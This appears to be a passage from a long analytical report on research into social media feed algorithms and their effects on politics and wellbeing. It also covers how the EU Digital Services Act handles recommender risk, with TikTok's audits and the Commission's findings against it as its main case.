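A browser extension recorded what both feeds showed some of the participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, and posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The largest change was in posts by news organisations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Gauthier and colleagues emphasise the activists' posts, but people may also have changed their views because they saw less news. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who switched feeds got both changes.

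### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

People who switched to the algorithm ended up with political views close to those of people who had used it all along. The views of people who switched away from it hardly changed, shifting 0.017 SD in the conservative direction on an index of political views. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 around that estimate, whereas a full reversal would have been about −0.12.

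Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduces users to conservative activists, and some users follow them. If those users later return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts they follow. Among participants whose feeds the researchers could record, conservative accounts supplied about 15% of the chronological feed for those who had stayed on it and about 24% for those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed.

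This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that the effect lasts relies on comparing people who had initially chosen different feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often white and better educated, and they used X more. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that the groups may also differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who changed their minds, about Ukraine for example, may also have kept their new opinions without any help from their feeds, because they had no particular reason to change back.

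A better test would be to switch the algorithm on for everyone for seven weeks, then switch it off for a random half. To test whether the follow lists matter, a third group could go back to the chronological feed with their old lists restored.

Whatever the mechanism, a company can't show that its algorithm hasn't influenced users' views by switching it off for a few weeks and finding that those views stay the same, because the influence can persist after the algorithm is switched off.

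### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Many people nevertheless read a much larger set of experiments that way. Academics ran these with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, which moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. It ran from October to December with 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

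The change had a large effect on what people did and saw. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants with ranked feeds spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those with chronological feeds spent 37% more. So the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

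On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from about 2.6% to 4.4%. An auditor's choice between the chronological feed and Facebook's ranking would therefore depend on how much they valued civility relative to reliable sources.

The researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, affective polarisation, polarisation over issues or other main political attitudes.

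Two related experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other political side, but none of eight preregistered measures of attitude changed. Another team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, but users also knew less about the news, since reshares had carried plenty of sound reporting too.

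Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* draws a different lesson from the same experiments, namely that algorithmic choices clearly affect how much divisive content people consume. That is right, but exposure to such content matters for judging feeds only if it is bad in itself or affects people later, and these experiments found no sign of later effects on attitudes.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people also get political information elsewhere.

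### Re-ranking X from a browser

Both of these studies replaced one whole feed with another. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) instead changed the position of one kind of post. X was not involved in the experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed, sent it to a server for scoring and displayed it in a new order about three seconds later.

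A language model scored each political post on eight factors, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of the eight. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes began.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024, which 1,256 people completed. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, one experiment moved the hostile posts far down the feed for half its participants. The other added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The remaining people in each experiment kept their ordinary feeds.

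| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to them | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, next day (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues find that the changes in warmth are equivalent to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. This comparison makes a two-point change sound large, but the three-year figure partly reflects how slowly the national average moves. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared from participants' answers by the follow-up survey.

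The two experiments had effects of similar size, which is odd because, at the average of 158 posts a day, a 91% cut removes about 15 hostile posts while a 23% increase adds only about 4. The added posts all came from the participant's own side, and perhaps these harden feelings more than attacks from opponents do. The true effects may also differ a good deal, since the intervals are wide (0.2 to 4.1 for the gain in warmth).

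### What could explain the disagreement

| | Facebook and Instagram | X, whole feed | X, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2020 | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 |
| Length of the change | Three months | Seven weeks | One week |
| What changed | Ranked feed to chronological | Either direction | Position or number of hostile posts |
| Political share of the feed | 13.5% and 5.3% | 47% to 50% | 32% |
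| Views on policy and current events | No significant change | More conservative when switched on | Not a main outcome |
| Feelings about the other party | No significant change | No significant change | Changed by about 2 points |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Facebook and Instagram experiments only took people off an algorithm they were used to. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in attitudes when they did this on X. Opinions on X changed when people switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one, which the Meta experiments did not test.

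The studies also measured different things. Polarisation is the distance between two camps, so if every voter moved equally far to the right, a study of polarisation would find no effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Meta researchers measured other attitudes too. But Gauthier and colleagues asked about a war in its second year and criminal investigations that were in the news that summer, and views about new events are probably easier to change than feelings about a party that someone has voted against for twenty years.

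Piccardi and colleagues did change how people felt about the other party, perhaps because their treatment was so narrow. They only moved hostile posts up or down, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it brought more politics and more untrustworthy sources but less incivility. If those changes pushed people in opposite directions, the total effect could be near zero even though each change had an effect. Moving only hostile posts avoids this cancellation. The researchers also chose people whose feeds were at least 5% political. They measured feelings only during the treatment week and the day after, so the change may have faded soon afterwards.

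Political posts make up much more of the feed on X than on Meta's platforms, although the studies defined such posts differently. When 95% of an Instagram feed is non-political, with posts about subjects such as holidays and recipes, reordering it is unlikely to have much effect on users' politics.

Chance is a weaker explanation. The Meta samples were large, and Nyhan and colleagues describe their null results as precise. In the re-ranking study, the two next-day effects on warmth are only just statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.036), but they point in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted, and the answers people gave while scrolling are consistent with these effects.

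Experiments in which people leave a platform give some support to the idea that the effect comes through the accounts people follow, since leaving cuts them off from those accounts as well as from the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation around the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though not by enough to meet the researchers' preregistered threshold. This evidence is weak, however, because people who leave also lose their friends' posts and gain free time.

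If ranking has changed what people post, none of these studies could detect the resulting harm that reaches both groups. Milli and colleagues point out this limit for the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Moving a few thousand volunteers to another feed gives politicians no reason to write differently.

### How much use people would have chosen in advance

Political attitudes are at best a small part of how well someone's life is going. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure something closer to welfare, namely how much of people's use goes beyond what they would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so "social media" in its results includes ordinary browsing.

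The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. Using the apps less now evidently makes people want them less later, which economists call habit formation.

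Another random group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and users usually could not override them on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%). On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Someone who simply enjoyed long sessions would not pay to have them cut short, so this is good evidence that people expect to overrule their own plans.

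The 22 minutes understate the problem, because overuse also builds habits that increase later use. To estimate the long-run total, Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results. It predicts that people with no self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day. This figure depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how fast habits fade, though most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger one.

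The control group also kept underestimating its future app use, by about 6 minutes a day or 4%, even after reminders of its past use. An average error of 4% is close to the accurate forecasts that Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but a minority of participants may have been wrong by much more.

The average also hides large differences in overuse. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that revisits the experiment, puts overuse at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A feed that suits the first group could be doing a lot of harm to the second while barely changing the average.

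An auditor should not quote the 31% as the share of use that recommender systems cause, because the experiment didn't change anyone's feed. People might also overuse a chronological feed or news sites. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers could give people either a ranked or a chronological feed and offer half of each group the time limits. If the limits cut use by much more among people with the ranked feed, the ranking is probably making self-control harder. The 31% figure also dates from 2020, before short videos became a large part of social media.

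The study uses the user's plan as its standard of welfare, much as the models of users use the reflective self's preferences. It therefore cannot show whether a person who planned to spend 20 minutes on a feed, but spent 50 and enjoyed them, made a mistake.

### Dollars, moods and traps

The same experiment allows other measures of welfare, and they give quite different impressions of social media.

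| What counts as welfare | Result |
|---|---|
| What users would pay for a platform | $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for each platform in the US |
| Use that matches the user's own plans | A loss from overuse worth about $20 billion a year in the US |
| How people say they feel | A gain of 0.09 SD from cutting use by 39% |

The top row is consumer surplus, which is the most people would pay for something minus what they do pay. For a free app, this is its whole value to them. Allcott and colleagues take the range from their own and others' earlier work. They estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, then scale it up to 254 million American users. If each person overuses the apps by 48 minutes a day, the loss is less than 30 cents per excess hour. People evidently get almost as much from those hours as they would from the alternatives. On this accounting,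 social media is well worth having even though people use it too much.

Using the apps less for a few weeks slightly improved people's wellbeing in the survey, by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not significant. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the gain is roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. The group that only had time limits gained 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, leaving Facebook for four weeks also produced a gain of 0.09 SD.

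Political knowledge and well-being can move in opposite directions. The title of a paper on another field experiment gives the main result: *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help*. A citizen who thinks she has a duty to follow politics might accept feeling worse in order to know more.

Willingness to pay has further problems as a measure of welfare. A rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same pleasure, so adding up dollars gives more weight to rich people's pleasure. People who can't stop using an app may also demand a large sum to give it up, which would count as a large benefit.

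A more surprising problem arises when people use an app because everyone else does. Suppose a student would rather that a video app did not exist, and would pay $10 a month to be rid of it. While her friends are on it, though, staying away means missing their jokes and plans, which would cost her $60. Let v be her value from using the app compared with a world without it, and c the cost of being the only one left out. If a researcher asks what she would accept to leave on her own, she will ask for

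v + c, measured against being left out: −10 + 60 = $50.

The researcher records a benefit of $50 a month for a student, although the app makes her $10 worse off than if it had never existed. With a thousand students like her, the usual method finds a surplus of $50,000, while the students would together pay $10,000 for the app to vanish. None of them has a self-control problem. Each is making the best choice available, so limits on her own phone would make her worse off.

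In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment that asked people to put a value on leaving social media by themselves and on leaving together with other users. Some users would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included. An estimate of surplus based only on how people value leaving by themselves therefore can't show that a platform makes its users better off as a group. Allcott and colleagues also leave out the effects users have on one another, and warn that one person's overuse may lead her friends to use the apps more.

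These measures mostly concern whether people use an app at all, whereas an auditor of a recommender wants to know what the ranking adds. Donnelly and co-authors tested this more directly in a large field experiment. According to Uğurel and Yabe's summary, personalised rankings gave consumers substantial but uneven gains compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers. Learning from people's behaviour can therefore serve them well. But a shopper, unlike someone scrolling a feed, usually knows what she came for and pays for what she takes, so her choices are better evidence of what benefits her than another ten minutes spent watching videos would be.

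### From an effect to a verdict

An experiment can estimate how much a feed changes each outcome, but, as with the three invented feeds, someone still has to decide how much each change matters. For people who switched to X's algorithm, the effects were about 0.14 SD on engagement, 0.12 SD on conservative views and −0.03 SD on wellbeing. People who accept all three estimates can still judge the algorithm differently. Someone who values only engagement will conclude that it works, while Republican and Democratic strategists will disagree about whether the shift towards conservative views is good.

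The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.10 to +0.04 SD for the algorithm's effect on wellbeing. This includes zero, but it also includes a loss as large as the gain people got from being paid to cut their use, so the experiment can't support the claim that the algorithm "did not affect wellbeing". The study also did not test Musk's own standard, because none of the reported outcomes measures how much of their time on X people regretted. One more survey question would have been enough to test it.

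Many readers will still feel that something is wrong when a company's software moves its users' politics. They might hold that no platform should push opinion in any direction without telling people. An advantage of this standard is that its supporters can check their consistency by asking whether they would object as much if the shift had been to the left. They can also apply it without taking a view on Ukraine or immigration.

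Saying that an algorithm pushes users' views in one direction requires a neutral feed to compare it with, and the chronological feed is a doubtful candidate. It contained more than twice as many posts from news organisations as the algorithmic feed. A defender of X could say that the chronological feed had kept users' views further to the left, and that the algorithm removed that influence. The experiment equally supports this account and the claim that the algorithm pushed users to the right, because it measured only the difference between the feeds. One-sided influence can also be welcome, as when a feed leads people to drop a false belief about vaccines.

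People agree more easily on a change that improves one outcome and makes nothing else worse. Piccardi and colleagues present their re-ranking in roughly this way. Users felt warmer towards their opponents and less angry while scrolling, and the researchers found no significant effect on engagement, so they suggest that a platform could make the change with little harm to its business. Some people would still dispute that greater warmth is an improvement, for instance if they think the other party deserves their coldness.

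The claim about lost engagement is also weaker than it sounds. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw and reshared 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group, so their rates were 16% and 38% lower. Both differences could be due to chance in a study of this size, and Piccardi and colleagues expect any true effect to be small. But the experiment has not ruled out a loss of a third of reshares, which a platform would notice.

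## Legal audits and enforcement: judging risk without a measure of welfare

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators act against a feed without first settling how much a user's sleep, knowledge or enjoyment is worth. It requires the largest platforms to look for certain risks, reduce them and pay an outsider to check the work, but it sets no target for user welfare and doesn't prescribe how platforms rank posts. A regulator can then judge whether a company did these things properly. In practice, this still involves much of the question of whether the feed is good for people, because the regulator has to decide what counts as "effective" or "compulsive".

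### Duties in place of an objective

The Act imposes heavier duties on larger services, in what the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) calls a layered regime. The heaviest apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, added TikTok to the group in April 2023. Three articles matter most for recommender systems:

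- Article 34 requires a platform to identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design and use, including the design of its recommender.
- Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.
- Article 37 requires it to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance.

Cecilia Isola, a researcher at the Fondazione SERICS in Italy, points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026) that the Act never defines "systemic risk". It lists four areas instead: illegal content; fundamental rights; democracy and public security; and a group that covers public health, minors and users' physical and mental wellbeing. The law firm Slaughter and May summarises the wellbeing part as any "serious negative consequences" for a person.

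This is the nearest the Act comes to a welfare objective, and it covers only harms. A full measure of welfare would let an evening's pleasure make up for a bad night's sleep, but under Article 34 the platform has to assess the lost sleep however much the user enjoyed the evening. The enjoyment does matter under Article 35, because a measure that spoiled the feed for millions to spare a few people mild distress is unlikely to be proportionate. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh enjoyment against harm, so whoever judges proportionality has to choose a weight, much like the k in the example of the three feeds.

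It is also unclear whether Article 35 requires platforms to succeed in reducing risk or only to try. "Reasonable" and "proportionate" suggest that trying sensible measures is enough, while "effective" suggests that the measures have to work. If a safeguard halves the number of teenagers who see a harmful run of videos, a company can call it effective, but a critic can object that the other half still see one.

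### Who sets the benchmarks

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs the yearly audits. Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. The auditor bases her criteria on this information, decides how large a shortfall has to be before it matters, and plans her tests. Her report must describe the plan and any later changes. The standard is therefore set in advance, but the audited company supplies the benchmarks and selects the auditor.

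In a published audit report on YouTube covering August 2023 to May 2024, Google's managers take responsibility for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks, as needed". Google repeated the statement in the next year's report on its Play app store. So where the law leaves a term open, the company decides what it means, and the auditor starts from that interpretation.

Deloitte, an audit firm, noted that numerous auditors and platforms had recommended using internal benchmarks, as the final rules do. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies, objected to an earlier draft, arguing that auditors may assess compliance with the law but can't give legal advice. It also warned that reports could differ widely if auditors chose their own methods. Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, agreed that auditors shouldn't define the criteria. It wanted the Commission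 or an independent body to define them, with each platform's own criteria as a stopgap.

Their objection has some force. An auditor who decides that a teenager may see ten sad videos a day, but not eleven, is in effect making law. A company that picks the number is doing the same, and has a much larger stake in the answer. Common criteria of the kind Forvis Mazars proposed would be better than leaving the choice to either, since readers could then compare platforms.

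The rules give an auditor some room to disagree with a weak benchmark. Suppose a platform allows up to 30 dieting videos in every 100, and the auditor counts 28 but thinks anything above 10 is dangerous. She can give a "positive with comments" conclusion, meaning that the platform complied but she has remarks about its benchmark. The rules also require her to assess whether the company analysed each risk appropriately and whether its measures are effective, so she could instead decide that a limit of 30 doesn't reduce the risk and give a negative conclusion. The rules support either conclusion, but the positive one is safer for a firm that hopes to be hired again.

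Publishing a benchmark at least lets outsiders dispute it. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) is critical of the first audit reports overall, but counts the disclosure of platforms' benchmarks among their few useful features.

The prescribed methods also have weaknesses. To judge a safeguard, auditors must compare how the platform dealt with the risk before and after introducing the safeguard. If sad videos become rarer in July, the cause may be the safeguard or the end of the exam season. It would be much better to compare users who have the safeguard with a random group who don't, as platforms already do for new features. Auditors must test a company's internal controls, but they have to test the recommender itself only if they have reasonable doubts or judge a test necessary.

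### Why most platforms fail their audits

The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared the first two rounds of audits. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% of the total, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Yet in the second round, for which 23 platforms and search engines published reports, KPMG counted 19 negative overall opinions.

Both figures can be right because a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 40 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each would pass them all only about 8% of the time (0.94⁴⁰). At that rate, fewer than two platforms in 23 would avoid a negative opinion.

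A platform can fail for an error in a transparency report, so the overall opinion reveals little about its feed. The only fully positive opinion went to Stripchat, an adult webcam site, but this doesn't show that its users are better off than those of other platforms. In the first round, according to Gjorgjiev (2026), Wikipedia was the only service whose report contained no negative conclusions.

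The rise in positive conclusions may mean that the services have become safer, but companies may also have improved their paperwork or chosen benchmarks that are easier to meet. KPMG adds that the Commission's investigations still limit the overall conclusions. The audits may therefore be least informative about the most disputed duties.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission can investigate a platform whatever its auditor concluded. It opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and has since issued findings on separate parts of the case. The table summarises the two that concern the recommender's effect on wellbeing. The February entry is based on Computer Weekly, and the November entry on the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*.

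| | 6 February 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Addictive design | Repeated recommendations of harmful content |
| Features criticised | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommender | Use of viewing and likes to choose more videos of the same kind |
| Harm feared | Compulsive use | Sadness, anxiety, poor body image, worsening eating disorders |
| Safeguards found wanting | Screen-time tools, parental controls | Diversified recommendations, "not interested" button |
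| Changes suggested | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, test the algorithm regularly |

In each case the Commission alleges that TikTok neither assessed the risk adequately nor reduced it effectively. In July the Commission also preliminarily found that minors' accounts were not safe enough, partly because TikTok recommended public videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to strangers, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

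The European Commission's February notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), applied the charge to physical as well as mental wellbeing. Investigators were concerned about minors' use of the app at night and how often people reopened it, according to PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*. They thought a constant supply of new videos could put users into an "autopilot mode" that weakens self-control. The Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* explains that investigators judged the screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and the parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up.

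A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The November case is about what people see and relies heavily on how the system works. TikTok treats watching or liking a video about weight loss as a sign of interest and recommends more. The Commission says the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) cites a Politico report that this is the first time Brussels has treated engagement-based recommendation as a breach.

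TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reported. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, a spokesperson added that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. An experiment could largely settle this factual dispute. Researchers could give pairs of test accounts the same viewing history, press "not interested" on one account in each pair, and count the similar videos each received over the following week.

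Lisa Dittmer, who researches children's digital rights at Amnesty International, thinks the findings closely echo two of Amnesty's own studies. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) says the studies documented how TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that the feed had made teenagers' struggles worse. Their accounts are a serious reason to suspect harm and to make TikTok investigate, but they can't show how common the harm is or how these teenagers would have fared with another feed.

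The Commission's suggestions to drop viewing time as a signal and give explicit choices more weight treat stated preferences as a better guide to welfare than revealed ones. That is probably right for a user who lingers over dieting videos she has asked not to see. But someone with an eating disorder may deliberately search for dieting videos and ask for more, and a feed based on her explicit choices would supply them. Neither kind of preference is a safe standard for the vulnerable users whom the Commission most wants to protect.

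All these findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and offer changes that might avoid a penalty. The Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. It can then issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had not fined TikTok under the Act by 24 November 2026, when Infobae reported on the case, though by Politico's count it had accused the company five times. The part of the case on advertising transparency ended in December 2025 with binding commitments.

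### TikTok's own account of the risk

TikTok's 2025 risk report is its response to Article 34. Isola (2026) reviewed it after the November findings in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok calls repeated videos on one theme "Concentrated Content". It accepts that watching them may harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules, and that its recommender may narrow what people see. TikTok thus concedes much of the mechanism the Commission describes, but the two disagree about how large the risk is and whether the safeguards work.

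TikTok rates each risk before and after its safeguards. It rates "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high in severity and likely in probability, which gives a medium-high risk before mitigation, and it rates the risk as medium afterwards. A single set of ratings covers both minors and adults, and combines extended use, repeated content, comparison with other people and dangerous challenges. The combined rating could still improve if dangerous challenges became rarer while runs of sad videos stayed just as common. ECNL (2026), a civil-society organisation, found a similar problem with the report's rating for effects on fundamental rights, which is also medium and which ECNL said lacked substantive information that would let a reader verify it.

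TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to keep its models from recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok doesn't publish how much repetition it tolerates, and states only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The limit matters because a company could describe either a rule against two sad videos in a row or a limit of one in twenty as dispersion. If a user watches 200 videos in an evening, the first rule would allow 100 sad ones and the second would allow 10.

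The Commission's public notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, doesn't give an acceptable level either. A regulator can fairly require a company to measure a risk before anyone has agreed how much of it is too much. But concluding that dispersion has failed is harder without some idea of what would count as success, and TikTok's lawyers will presumably argue this.

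To support the medium rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion works on videos that TikTok permits, so removals can't show whether it is effective. Suppose a teenager's feed would contain 40 permitted videos about despair and 2 that break the rules. Removing those 2 is worthwhile, and TikTok could then report that it had removed every video that broke the rules, but she would still see the other 40.

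TikTok also offers tools that users can operate themselves, and it measures these by how many people adopt them, for example about 2.6 million EU users in March 2025. Readers can't tell from a count like this whether a tool transforms people's feeds or does nothing. The count might even rise because the tool works badly, if people who keep seeing the same videos keep trying new settings.

For Isola, a safeguard is effective if it reduces how often, and for how long, users receive recommendations that harm through repetition. TikTok could measure exposure to repetition directly by switching dispersion off for a small random group of adults for a week and comparing the length of their runs of similar videos with everyone else's. This would show whether dispersion changes the feed, without requiring agreement on how much a run of 15 sad videos hurts. The ethical objection to withholding a safeguard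 from people who might need it is a good reason to exclude minors and users who had shown signs of distress.

TikTok has still gone further than Meta, its main competitor. Isola found that Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram don't list wellbeing as a separate risk area. Meta says effects on health can arise in every area, so it considers them when it scores the severity of each risk. This is a defensible way to organise the reports, but Isola found no dedicated analysis of features that drive engagement, and no measures against excessive use. TikTok's list of risks did not mention excessive use in 2023 either. The company added a category for online wellbeing in 2024, after the Commission had opened its investigation, along with a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors.

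### Addiction and compulsion as legal standards

Article 34 doesn't mention addictive design. In a December 2023 resolution, the European Parliament complained that EU law didn't do enough about it and asked the Commission to address it through Articles 34 and 35. The Commission did so in its February findings by treating addictive features as a risk to physical and mental wellbeing.

Isola accepts that "addictive design" still lacks a precise definition. She proposes treating it as a combination of features, personal data and algorithms that a company arranges to keep people using a service for as long as possible. The combination includes unpredictable rewards. Users don't know whether the next video will be good, and this uncertainty makes them more likely to keep scrolling, as with a slot machine. An auditor could look for such a design without examining any users. But the definition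 would cover almost any feed that maximises time spent, including one whose users are glad of all the time they spend on it, so it needs a further test if "addictive" is to mean more than "built for engagement".

"Compulsive use" comes closer to a welfare standard because it describes the user rather than the product. It implies that users would stop if they were fully in control, so their considered wishes count for more than their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same choice when they give priority to what users want on reflection. By relying on the concept of compulsive use, the Commission has chosen one theory of welfare over others.

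Night-time use and frequent reopening, which the Commission points to as signs of compulsion, are engagement data and less decisive than the term "compulsion" suggests. A boy who opens the app at 2 a.m. may be unable to stop, or he may be awake for some other reason and glad of the company. The log looks the same in both cases, as it did for Ana and Beth. Lost sleep is bad for him either way, and the law covers it as a matter of physical wellbeing, whether or not his use is compulsive.

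An obvious objection is that a company should not have to pay billions for breaking a rule that nobody can state. The social media researcher Carolina Are told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term. The objection is weaker against the claim that TikTok failed to assess the risk. Heavy use by children at night is an obvious warning sign, and a company can be at fault for not looking into it even if the cause turns out to be harmless. The objection is stronger against the claim that TikTok's safeguards failed, because that claim depends on how much compulsive use there was to prevent and how much remained.

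Platforms could game a precise definition of compulsive use. If regulators defined it as exceeding one's own time limit by half, a platform could improve its score by making limits harder to find or by suggesting generous ones. The current standard is vague, which makes it harder to game but gives honest companies less guidance. As a workable compromise, regulators could require several published measures, including some that the platform does not control, such as surveys by outside researchers.

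### Rules about features, and lawsuits about intent

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would partly avoid the problem by regulating features directly. According to Isola, it may require companies to give consumers accessible and effective controls to turn off features that can encourage excessive or compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. An auditor could check in a few minutes whether an app has these controls, without measuring welfare.

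The Digital Services Act provides for a feed without personalisation, but a Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. Users may prefer the personalised feed, but they may equally not know about the alternative, or find it dull because little effort has gone into it. The figure suggests that a right to opt out will leave most people's feeds unchanged, whether or not those feeds serve them well.

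Dittmer argues for binding rules in place of quick fixes. Under such rules, regulators would not have to prove for each platform that a feature is risky. But the rules would also restrict some harmless uses, probably including autoplay in a playlist of piano music, and companies might replace a banned feature with another that has the same effect. A rule about autoplay also would not change the ranking formula, so it could do little about a feed that recommends dieting videos, even if the user has to tap each one to play it.

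In the United States, much of the scrutiny that regulators provide in Europe has come from lawsuits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Measuring Risk I* compares Meta's and TikTok's European risk assessments with complaints against the two companies in American courts. Both the assessments and the complaints cover compulsive use, lost sleep, self-harm and eating disorders among minors. The report also finds critical gaps between what the companies tell the public about these risks and what they do to reduce them.

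Most US states sued Meta, accusing it of deliberately designing features that hooked children on Instagram and Facebook, and of concealing internal research on the harm. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle, according to *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, a report by the news agency DPA on TechCentral.ie. The states made claims about what Meta intended and hid, as well as about children's welfare. Internal documents could prove concealment even if experts never agreed on how much the features harmed the average child. Companies settle for many reasons, so the payment doesn't establish that the features were addictive.

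### Lawful harm and harmless breaches

A platform can meet its legal duties and still harm people. Suppose a feed seriously harms one in a thousand of a platform's 50 million users, or 50,000 people. The company studies the problem honestly and introduces a safeguard that cuts the number to 20,000, and every known way of reducing it further would ruin the service for everyone else. The company has arguably done all that Article 35 requires, even though its feed still seriously harms 20,000 people.

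The Act may not cover small losses, even when they affect many people. If 30 million of those users each spend 15 minutes a day on the feed that they later regret, together they lose 7.5 million hours a day. It is doubtful that any one of them has suffered "serious" consequences in the Act's sense. A welfare objective that added up everyone's losses might rank this above the harm to the 20,000, while the Act prioritises people who are badly hurt. Many would agree with that priority, but it is a choice about whose losses count.

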